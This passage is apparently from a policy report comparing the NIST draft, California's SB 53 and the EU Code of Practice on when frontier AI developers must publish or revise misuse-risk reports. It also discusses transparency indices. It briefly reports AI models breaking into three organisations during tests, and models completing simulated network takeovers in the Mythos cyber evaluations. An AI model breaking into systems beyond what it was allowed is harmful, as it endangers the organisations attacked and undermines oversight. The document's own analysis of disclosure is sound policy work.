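Disclosing incidents can also bring political trouble. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for more information. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions the company had not fully answered, such as which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered. The episode is at best weak support for disclosing less. A company that had disclosed nothing would have received no such letter, but Casar was asking for the kind of detail that a fuller first disclosure would have included.

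The good-faith exemption seems a reasonable answer to the fear of penalties, because it protects a developer that reports its best judgement and turns out to be wrong. But it does little to stop a developer from leaving a bad result out of its summary.

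## Which releases call for a new report

NIST, California and the EU all link reports to releases, but they describe the release differently. The wording matters because developers change their models all the time. A company might train a model further, loosen a filter, connect the model to new tools or sell a cheaper version. Any of these could affect what a malicious user can do, but not all of them clearly call for a new report.

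### The wording of the triggers

NIST's wording is the loosest. Practice 7.1 recommends that developers update their reports regularly, "e.g., with each new major version of the model". New versions are only an example, so a developer that updated its report every January would also be following the recommendation. The glossary doesn't define "major version". Programmers usually use the term for a change in the number before the first dot, but AI companies don't have to number their models that way.

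NIST is stricter about internal risk assessment than about publication. Under Practice 5.2, developers assess the misuse risk of each planned deployment and consider whether it would increase the number of people with access to the model or their level of access. A deployment could therefore require a new internal assessment but not a new public report.

In California, the report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines "deploy" as giving a third party a frontier model to use, change, copy or combine with other software. The definition applies regardless of the number of customers or whether access is free. It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or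 evaluating" the model. Without that exclusion, a developer would have to publish its report before an outside firm could run the tests that the report describes. Models used only inside the company are also excluded.

The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The law also requires them to comply with those frameworks, so a developer that writes a clear test has to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This seems a sensible approach to a technology that changes quickly, as long as developers write a usable test.

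OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, doesn't define what counts as a substantial modification under SB 53. The closest passage lists grounds for updating a Model Report, such as a material change in capabilities through further training, but it applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework at all, so outsiders may never learn what test they use. Even so, Anthropic has proposed the same phrase for federal law, under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

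SB 53 also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare the new one with. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 10 points on a hacking test as substantial. Its last report covered a model that scored 50, and it then releases versions that score 56, 61 and 67 (all invented figures). If it compares each version with the one before, none of the three needs a report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the version that scores 61 needs a report.

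The comparison with the last reported model is clearly better, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar one. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Small gains therefore add up until they require a new analysis. The policy's section on Risk Reports doesn't attach a number to "significantly", so Anthropic still has a lot of discretion.

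In the EU, the Model Report is due by the time a signatory places the model on the market, which under the AI Act's definition, adopted by the Code, means first making it available in the EU. Samwald and colleagues add that one model can have many versions, including ones with different tuning, tools or safeguards, but they don't explain in their glossary when a version has changed enough to count as a new model. This matters less than it would in California, because a signatory must also update its report if a deliberate change materially undermines its case for release, and finish the update before customers get the changed model.

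The Code's good-faith delay lets a signatory submit the full report up to 15 business days, or about three weeks, late. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It can leave out the detailed account of the tests and safeguards, as well as any outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office could therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while customers are already using the model. The signatory still has to complete its full risk assessment before launch.

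### Six hard cases

| Release | NIST draft | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point release | Probably no new report | Report due if the model is new or substantially modified | Report for a new model, or an update if the case for release no longer holds |
| Same weights, looser safeguards | No new version | Unclear | Same model, but may need an update first |
| New tools or more computing at use | No new version | Unclear | Same model, but may need an update first |
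| Preview for selected customers | Unclear | Report due unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation | Report probably due if EU customers take part |
| Version fine-tuned by another company | Little emphasis on publishing | Probably no report from anyone | Depends on whether that company counts as a provider |
| Smaller, cheaper model | May be outside the draft | May be outside the law | Report due if the model has systemic risk, with lighter duties if it is similarly safe |

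**Point releases.** A name such as GPT-6.1 Sol suggests a small step from GPT-6. Read literally, NIST's example wouldn't require a new report for such a release, however much the model's capabilities had grown. The California and EU triggers don't depend on the version number, but a developer could still argue that the change was too small to require a new report.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a report on a point release can be useful. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous. Outsiders could examine OpenAI's reading of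 the framework because the company had explained it in the safety report released with the model.

Loosening the safeguards on a model can matter more than months of extra training, even if the weights stay the same. For example, a developer might launch a model with a cyber filter, publish its report, and three months later sell the same weights to some customers without the filter. In Anthropic's Firefox test, attacks succeeded about ten times as often with the safeguards off.

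NIST would want a new internal assessment because this is a new deployment, even though there is no new version. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the filter is part of the model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, which suggests that a filter running alongside the weights is separate from the model. On that reading, removing the filter doesn't modify the model, and no report is due. But the law also defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system", which a court could read to include the filter.

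The EU Code handles this case best. When signatories assess a model's risk, they generally have to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The original Model Report should therefore already cover the unfiltered version, if the developer had it at the time.

**New tools or more computing power during use.** A model with a web browser or more time to work on each request may be able to do things it couldn't do at launch. Samwald and colleagues list both changes as possible grounds for an update. SB 53 counts only the computing power used for training, and gives no guidance on whether a new tool modifies a model. OpenAI at least disclosed such a change when it added its appendix on always-on agents to Astra's system card.

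**Previews.** A bank that uses an unreleased model to defend its own network is a third party using the model, so California requires the developer to publish a report first. A testing firm that tries to break the same model falls under the exception. In many previews, customers use the model for real work and also send the developer their findings. The statute doesn't define how to determine the primary purpose, or whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts. A developer could call a commercial preview an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if the customers were paying and nobody was collecting results.

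NIST encourages releases in stages, starting with a limited audience, but doesn't specify at which stage the report should appear. In the EU, a paid preview for European customers would probably count as placing the model on the market, but a preview only for Americans would not. The AI Office might therefore receive the first report on a model months after the model's first commercial use.

**Versions fine-tuned by someone else.** Suppose a small company downloads a frontier model, trains it further on hacking exercises and offers the result to the public. Under SB 53, the modified model can still be a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training counts toward the law's threshold. But the reporting duty applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The small company has used only a tiny fraction of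 it, and the original developer didn't release the modified version, so probably neither has to report on it.

NIST advises companies that adapt a model to start from the original developer's information and pay particular attention to the guidance on safeguards and monitoring. It covers disclosure under a separate objective, which it does not emphasize for these companies. Whether the EU Code applies to the small company depends on whether the AI Act treats it as a provider. The original developer's Model Report should still address the possibility of such adaptation, since the Code requires tests of how well safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning.

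NIST's draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and California's SB 53 covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer makes a small model by modifying a large one, SB 53 counts the large model's training toward that threshold. It doesn't clearly do so if the developer trains the small model from scratch on the large model's answers, so a small model with much of the large one's skill could fall outside the law.

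A cheaper model can also be more useful to a criminal even if it is less capable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the large model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts at a hacking task, at $20 per attempt, and the small one in 4 percent, at $2 per attempt. On average, a success costs $200 with the large model and $50 with the small one. A criminal with a fixed budget who can keep trying would get four times as many successes from the small model.

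### The EU exemption for similarly safe models

A full assessment of every variant would be wasteful, and the EU Code reduces a signatory's duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for reduced duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

To use the exemption, the developer needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and had a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code presumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A rival's closed model will rarely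 qualify, because the developer would normally need its weights and everything else required for a full assessment.

The new model then has to meet all of these criteria:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
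- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. In the example of the cheap hacking model, the low price could disqualify the model even with reassuring benchmark scores, because the developer could foresee that criminals would make many more attempts.

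If a model qualifies as similarly safe for all its systemic risks, the signatory can skip outside evaluation, the public summary and the six-monthly update to the Model Report. It must still submit the Model Report and justify in it the absence of outside evaluators, so the AI Office can check the claim that the model is similarly safe. The public may never see that claim, which is strange because a developer could state its reasons in a page or two without revealing anything sensitive.

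The exemption includes some protection against small increases in risk adding up from one model to the next. A reference model released after the Code must have undergone the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues describe similarly safe models as ones whose developers skipped or reduced parts of that assessment, so a model released under the exemption probably can't serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped.

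### Why release is a useful trigger, and where it fails

The argument for tying reports to releases has three premises: the risk changes when the model changes, release is the last point when disclosure can affect the decision to release, and developers are running the tests anyway.

The first premise is often true, since a new model can have skills that its predecessor lacked. But version names are commercial choices, and a company can call a large advance 5.1 and a small one 6. Even a point release can matter to an attacker, as when Fable 5.1 loosened its rules on searching code for vulnerabilities. This objection seems decisive against NIST's "major version" test, because NIST gives developers no other. It is much weaker against a rule based on what changed in the model, its safeguards or its users.

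The premise about timing is strongest for downloadable models, since nobody can recall the weights. For a hosted model, a report published after launch can still lead the developer to restrict or withdraw access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after its launch. The rules also give outsiders little chance to influence the release itself, because California allows a developer to publish the report when it deploys the model, and the EU doesn't require it until the model goes on the market.

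Making the report due at release can still improve the company's own decision, because staff have to write down why they think the risk is acceptable while the company can delay the release, and they know outsiders will read at least part of the explanation. For a downloadable model, though, publishing the report a few weeks before release would be much more useful.

The premise that publishing adds little work also has some support. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes thorough testing before the company releases new models. If the results already exist, publishing them takes much less work than producing them. But a fixed launch date may leave too little time for the tests. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of model evaluation, and a company that is behind schedule may shorten the tests rather than postpone the launch. Even a careful test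 can miss capabilities, and OpenAI treats those it elicits in one round of testing as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

Risk can also change without a release, for example when someone discovers a new way around a filter. No release trigger would catch this, which is a good reason to add other triggers but not to drop the release trigger. Without it, a developer would be selling a new model while relying on a report about an old one.

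### The workload, and whether short addenda would help

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September. The average gap between launches was at most four weeks. Testing the four later models one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 80 of the about 82 business days in that period. A company can test several models at once, but NIST notes that few people have the expertise to evaluate some misuse risks, and extra computers don't solve that problem. Outside reviewers would also have had to read five sets of results in less than four months.

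A short addendum could reduce this work. It would state what has changed since the last full report, which results still apply and what the developer has retested. The EU Code already allows something similar, since signatories don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate and must explain each update to a Model Report in a changelog. Under SB 53, an addendum could probably serve as the transparency report if it contained all the required facts and summaries. In its policy, Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports and to justify each grouping. It publishes those reports every three to six months rather than with each release.

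Developers would need a quick way to decide which models need more than an addendum. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI fully assesses its frontier models at least once a year. When it releases an updated model, it may run smaller tests to help decide whether a report needs an update. OpenAI describes using lighter tests in a similar way. Both companies write that they "may" run these tests, so neither promises to run them for every updated model.

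An addendum seems sufficient if the developer reruns the main misuse tests, finds no material gain over the last model with a full report, and hasn't weakened the safeguards or widened access. The EU criteria for similarly safe models are a good starting point if the developer publishes the comparison. By this standard, Fable 5.1 would have needed more than an addendum, at least on cybersecurity, because Anthropic had relaxed its restrictions. Whether an addendum is enough for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would depend on their test results and safeguards, not on their place in the product range.

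Addenda would also make more work for readers. After four of them, a reader who wants to know how a model handles requests about biological weapons might have to read five documents and work out which statements still apply. The developer could avoid this by keeping one complete, dated document for each family of models, with a list of changes at the front. Updating it would take more work than writing a two-page addendum, but far less than writing five full reports.

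## When a report should be revised between releases

An assessment can go out of date even if the model keeps its name, for instance when researchers find a better way to elicit the model's capabilities. Rules that require revisions only when a model is released miss many of these changes. Some rules therefore also require a revision when something undermines the published assessment (an event trigger) or after a fixed period (a calendar trigger).

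### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that wasn't on general release. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

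In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version of a model saved at a particular point in training), and it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview.

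The doubling from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. If the two checkpoints were equally good at the first attack, chance would split nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 percent at the usual significance level. The other simulation adds a little evidence, with a p-value of about 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint failed all ten attempts there.

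It's also unclear whether the model changed after release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the name "Mythos" covered an "early" internal checkpoint and a much stronger "April" version. Participants in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, received the April version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* likewise reports that partners received the checkpoint with the better result. If AISI's first test used the early checkpoint, its April figure may have described a model that partners never used. That would arguably be worse for readers than a change after release, because the figure would have been wrong for these users from the start. Giving the checkpoint's date next to each result would prevent this confusion.

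A developer that gets a result like this shouldn't wait for statistical proof before it reopens its assessment. The best estimate of the success rate has doubled, and a few dozen more runs are a small burden compared with the harm of misjudging who can safely have the model. Ten runs justify a retest and a dated note about it in the report, but not a claim that the risk has doubled.

The Decoder also reports that the latest models have saturated AISI's test environment. When a model already completes nearly everything in a test, further gains in capability barely change its score. A developer could rerun such a test every month, get the same result each time, and wrongly conclude that its report was still accurate.

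### What Measure 7.6 of the EU Code requires

Measure 7.6 combines both kinds of trigger. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks no longer holds up, or in the Code's words that it "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which, according to the Model Report itself, the justification would fail has come about.
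- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, how it tends to behave and what it has the means to do) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use.
- The use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one.
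- Developments have materially weakened the link between the test results and the real world, or materially improved the best testing methods, or given other reasons to think the assessment materially inaccurate.

The Mythos results would fit this list under either explanation. If Anthropic improved the model after the first test, its capabilities changed. If the first test used a weaker version than customers had, an assessment that relied on that test may have been inaccurate.

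The ground for revision about failed conditions is only as useful as the conditions the developer wrote at release. Someone can check whether "outsiders can reliably get past our cyber filter within two days", but a developer can argue for as long as it likes about whether "the threat landscape changes significantly". Mentioning similar models is useful because one company's incident can then prompt another company to revise its report. If criminals hack a hospital with a rival's model, a developer whose own model has about the same skills can't ignore the case just because its own logs show no misuse.

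The deadline for an update depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish both the update and the full risk assessment behind it before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for the update. The Code doesn't define that period, though it sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents.

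The deadline for revising a report starts when the developer becomes aware of a reason to revise it, so a developer that checked its model less would have to revise less often. The Code limits this by requiring signatories to monitor the model after release and run quick evaluations at trigger points, which they choose themselves and justify in their frameworks. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users or a new tool. Signatories also review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases to find serious incidents.

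Companies must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of a "confirmed" update. The glossary defines a confirmed report as one that has received the approvals required by its governance procedures. The five days therefore start when the company completes its sign-off, so slow internal approval delays the AI Office's access. The Code's good-faith delay can also be used for updates.

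The calendar rule applies to models that are among a signatory's most capable on the market. For these, the AI Office must get an updated Model Report at least every six months, with three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

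To satisfy the six-month rule, a signatory has to base its update on a full assessment of the risks. Every update also includes a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and what changed and why. A regulator can use the changelog to find the parts that need checking.

The public may see much less of this, because the Code's loose rule on public summaries covers updates too.

### California's timed duties

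SB 53 does not require a developer to revise a transparency report between releases. The closest requirement is to publish one when releasing a substantially modified model. The law's periodic deadlines apply to other documents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule". The law doesn't specify who judges whether the schedule is reasonable. On a plain reading, "any" means that a developer that carried out no such assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise, though its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

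These summaries cover a period that reports required only at release do not, because a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. A thief who stole the weights during that time, or an employee who misused the model, would have a capability that the public knew nothing about. But the summaries are confidential and deal with internal use, so they don't correct a public report on a model that customers already have. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that only the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't send them.

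Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. They have 30 days to publish and justify any material change. Such a change can affect how readers understand an older report. If a company raises its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities in March, a reader who looks up the new framework will interpret the January report's statement that the model "stays below our threshold" differently. The law requires the company to explain the new threshold but not to revise the report.

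The EU has a similar rule for frameworks. Signatories assess theirs every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their compliance with it. They must consider whether the framework suits their plans for developing and selling models over the next 12 months. They also list any failures to follow it, with reasons, and plan remedies for failures that might recur. The AI Office gets unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of its confirmation.

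### Intervals that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy has the clearest voluntary schedule, under which the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Of the calendar duties described here, this is the only one that regularly gives the public a new risk assessment. Because each report covers several models, it can also address changes not tied to a particular launch, such as the eleven-month gap in biological filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The main weakness is that the company can amend its own policy. Readers interested in one model also have to find the relevant passages in a document about all of them.

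xAI promises a full assessment once a year, which is a long interval for models that change every few months. OpenAI, much like the EU, uses events to trigger updates to a Model Report.

| Document | Interval | Recipient | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report, for a signatory's most capable models | 6 months | AI Office | Three exemptions |
| EU framework assessment | 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | AI Office, for any updated framework | "Appropriate" assessment |
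| California summaries on internal use | 3 months | Office of Emergency Services | Another reasonable schedule |
| California framework review | 1 year | Public, for any material change | Update "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | Public | The company can amend the policy |

### Fixed dates or events

The first argument for a fixed schedule is that it doesn't depend on the developer's judgment of whether a change is material. When events trigger revisions, the developer has good reasons to decide that a change isn't material, because a revision takes staff time and an honest one might oblige the company to restrict a product that is selling well. Even honest employees can leave a report out of date if they decide every doubtful case in favor of not revising. If a report is due on 1 August, it has to be revised whether or not employees agree that something important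 happened in May.

Reviewing a report on a fixed schedule also catches gradual changes. For example, a model might complete 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks at release, and the developer might then make four small updates over five months, each adding four percentage points (the figures are invented). No single update would look material, but the model would then complete 36 percent of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the report states. A developer that considered each update separately might never revise its report.

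The wording of Measure 7.6 seems well suited to this problem. The event trigger applies when capabilities have changed "materially", but the exemption from the six-monthly update applies only if they "have not changed". Taken literally, this wording means that even a small change removes the exemption. The developer in the example would therefore have to reassess the model after six months, even if it had judged each model update correctly on its own.

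But if something important happens at a random time in a six-month cycle, the next scheduled report is three months away on average, and nearly six at worst. AISI's two Mythos results were about a month apart. The dispute over the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards ended about three weeks after the model's launch. A reader relying on six-monthly updates would have learned of that bypass long after it could have affected any decision about using the model.

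More frequent scheduled revisions get new information to readers sooner, but they add work, and much of that work would only confirm what was already known. Readers also learn to skip reports that hardly change. Event triggers avoid both problems when they work properly, because staff revise the report only when something has changed.

Event-based triggers for revision work only if somebody notices the event. This is hardest with downloadable models, because the developer can't see how people use private copies. Other people may improve such a model through fine-tuning while the published weights stay the same. The developer could then argue that "the model" hasn't changed and claim the EU exemption from scheduled updates, in the situation where it is least likely to notice an event. The AI Office could answer that better fine-tuning methods reveal capabilities the assessment missed, which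 is itself a ground for revision, but it would first have to hear about those methods.

Using both triggers, as the EU does, is clearly better than choosing one. But the exemption for unchanged models goes a little too far, because attackers can get better at using a model that stays the same. A short statement every six months would fix most of this. The developer would confirm that the model hasn't changed and that it has checked for new jailbreaks, incidents and testing methods since the last report, and would list the tests it reran. The statement would take a page or two and could be public. Such statements could easily turn into boilerplate, but if they name the tests and give their dates, an outsider can at least show later that they were wrong.

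### Microsoft's objection to six-monthly reporting

Industry objected to fixed intervals while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that one six-monthly duty was not risk-based and would divert safety engineers and researchers to producing redundant documents. The Bundestag's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, as the filer. The subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

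Microsoft objected to reporting every six months on "adherence and adequacy assessments". In the final Code, adequacy refers to whether the safety framework's processes suit the risks, and adherence refers to whether the company follows them. Microsoft did not object to regular updates to Model Reports in that passage. It proposed replacing the six-monthly reports with reports on framework updates, plus updates to Model Reports as deemed necessary after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

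Microsoft got much of what it asked for on frameworks. The final Code requires the adequacy and adherence assessment every 12 months unless there are grounds for an earlier one. Its rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention a separate report on each assessment. That seems reasonable, because a company's framework usually changes more slowly than its models. The regulator probably wouldn't learn much from a twice-yearly report that the company still follows the same procedures.

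The same objection is much weaker against the six-monthly updates to Model Reports. The final Code exempts most of the cases where an update would be redundant: models that haven't changed, models that a stronger one is about to overtake, and models no riskier than one already assessed. For other models, signatories can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Most of the remaining work concerns the company's most capable models after they have changed, and safety staff should be spending their time on those anyway. Microsoft's paper also doesn't estimate the hours involved, so it's hard to know how heavy the burden would have been even under the draft.

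Microsoft's alternative also has a gap, because a "major shift" is a high bar that the drifting model in the example above might never meet. In the same submission, Microsoft asked for less monitoring after release. It argued that receiving and investigating reports from the companies that build on a model, and acting on them as appropriate, would be enough, partly because closer monitoring can threaten customers' privacy. The privacy concern is real, but a company that revises its transparency report only after major events, and learns of them mainly from its customers, could go a long time without revising it.

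The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained another six-monthly duty, which Microsoft didn't mention in its complaint about intervals. Signatories would have reviewed the effectiveness of their evaluations at least every six months and updated or dropped those that no longer worked, such as saturated benchmarks. A fixed schedule makes sense here because a test that has stopped distinguishing between models rarely produces a noticeable event, and staff busy with the next launch are unlikely to look for such tests.

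### A worked timeline

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and is also subject to SB 53. On 1 February it releases its most capable model in Europe and California. On 15 April it gives the model a new tool for running programs on a customer's servers for hours without supervision. On 1 June outside researchers publish a reliable way around the model's cyber filter. The model has been on sale for six months on 1 August, and the company plans to launch a stronger one on 20 August. Assume the company also follows Anthropic's interval for risk reports and published its last one on 1 February.

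| Date | EU Code | SB 53 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: release | Model Report | Transparency report | Published; interval starts | Public report |
| 15 April: new tool | Update completed beforehand, if the change is material | New report only if this is a substantial modification | Nothing yet | Perhaps an internal assessment |
| 1 June: safeguard failure | Update within a reasonable time | No revision of the report | Nothing fixed | No date for a revision |
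| 1 August: six months | Update, unless an earlier one restarted the period or an exemption applies | Summary on internal use, as on 1 May | Latest date for the next report | Nothing fixed |
| 20 August: stronger model | New Model Report | New transparency report | Separate analysis if significantly more capable | New public report, if it is a major version |

The April tool lets the model run unsupervised on a customer's servers, which is very likely a material change in what the model has the means to do. Under the EU Code, the developer should then have finished the assessment and the update before 15 April. The AI Office might still see the update after customers get the tool, because if the company confirmed the update on 14 April, the five business days would end about a week later. In California, whether a report is due depends on how the company's own framework defines a substantial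 modification. If the definition is based on further training, the company could conclude that no report is due.

The rules handle the June bypass less evenly than the other cases. If the Model Report relied on the cyber filter, the developer has to update the report, because its assessment now looks inaccurate and perhaps because one of the conditions it named has been met. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation, so the developer could easily defend finishing around the end of June or in early July. On a natural reading, the developer can deploy a repaired filter before the update is ready, because the update was triggered by the bypass, not the repair. If someone used the bypass in a serious attack, the separate incident deadlines would apply too.

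If a company reports in February that nobody has bypassed its filter, and someone does so before July, the report can stay online unchanged under SB 53. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would be taking a legal risk by repeating the claim in July. It is much less clear whether the law also requires the company to correct a statement that was true in February. If the company tightens its framework because of the bypass, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that follows NIST's draft could record the problem internally and wait for the next regular report.

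What happens on 1 August depends on the company's earlier updates. If it updated the Model Report in April and again around the end of June, the next six-monthly update would be due around the end of December, assuming each update restarts the period. That seems the natural reading of "at least every six months", though the Code doesn't include an explicit rule on this.

Suppose the company treated both events as immaterial and didn't update its report. It couldn't use the exemption for unchanged models, because the tool changed what the model can do. But the stronger model is due in 19 days, less than a month away, so the company can skip the August update. It still owes the June update, because the exemptions apply only to the six-monthly rule. If the launch slipped to October, the exemption would no longer apply, and the company should deliver the overdue update on the old model without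 waiting for the new model. The Code sets no separate deadline for that case.

The quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services are due on 1 May and 1 August if the company counts from the release date, though it may have chosen other dates. The August summary could be informative, since staff will probably already be using the stronger model by then, but the public won't see it. The risk report due by 1 August would be the first document in this timeline that has to give the public an updated assessment of the risk, two months after the bypass became public. None of these rules would prevent the company from publishing a dated correction in June, when customers most need it.

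After 20 August the old model may no longer be among the company's most capable, which would end its six-monthly updates. Many customers may keep using it because it is cheaper or they have built products around it. The EU's event triggers still apply to it, but the company will focus mostly on its successor.

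## What published reports contain and leave out

Outside researchers have scored what developers publish and found large gaps, even at the companies that disclose the most. Two of the main assessments grade whole companies on subjects ranging from training data to political pledges. A third checks the biology and chemistry tests in three model reports against the STREAM standard. The scorers didn't rerun the developers' tests, so a high score doesn't show that a company's claims are true or that its model is safe.

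### Scores for whole companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began in 2023, has 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

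Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Five deal directly with the model's risks, five with what the developer has done in the model to reduce them, and five with protections where people use it. A company that disclosed nothing on those 15 could still score 85, so a high total is weak evidence that it reports well on misuse.

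The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. All 13 companies could then respond, and the responses raised scores by 9.71 points on average and AI21 Labs' score by 19. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into its answers.

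The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues interpret the latest drop as a reversal of progress. The drop is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's overview page, says the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

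Meta's score fell by 29 points. The unchanged indicators can account for at most nine of these, so at least 20 come from indicators that were new or different. The way information was gathered also changed. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. A missing report can't explain Meta's fall, since Meta submitted one in both years. Comparing individual disclosures gives better evidence of a decline than comparing scores. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

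The other company-wide assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute published the averages. One of the six grades is for "Information Sharing". Four of its ten indicators are mainly about disclosure: the system prompt, the rules for the model's behaviour, serious incidents and extreme risks.

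Five other indicators cover commitments and participation, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The last indicator covers the company's stance on safety regulation. A company could therefore lose marks for its political positions even if it published excellent test results. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, so readers can't recalculate the grade from the four alone.

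| Developer | Transparency Index, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Information Sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group (26 to 46) | −5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group | −14 | B− |
| Google | Middle group | −6 | B− |
| Meta | Middle group | −29 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | First scored in 2025 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | First scored in 2025 | D |
| Mistral | Bottom group (average 15) | −37 | D− |

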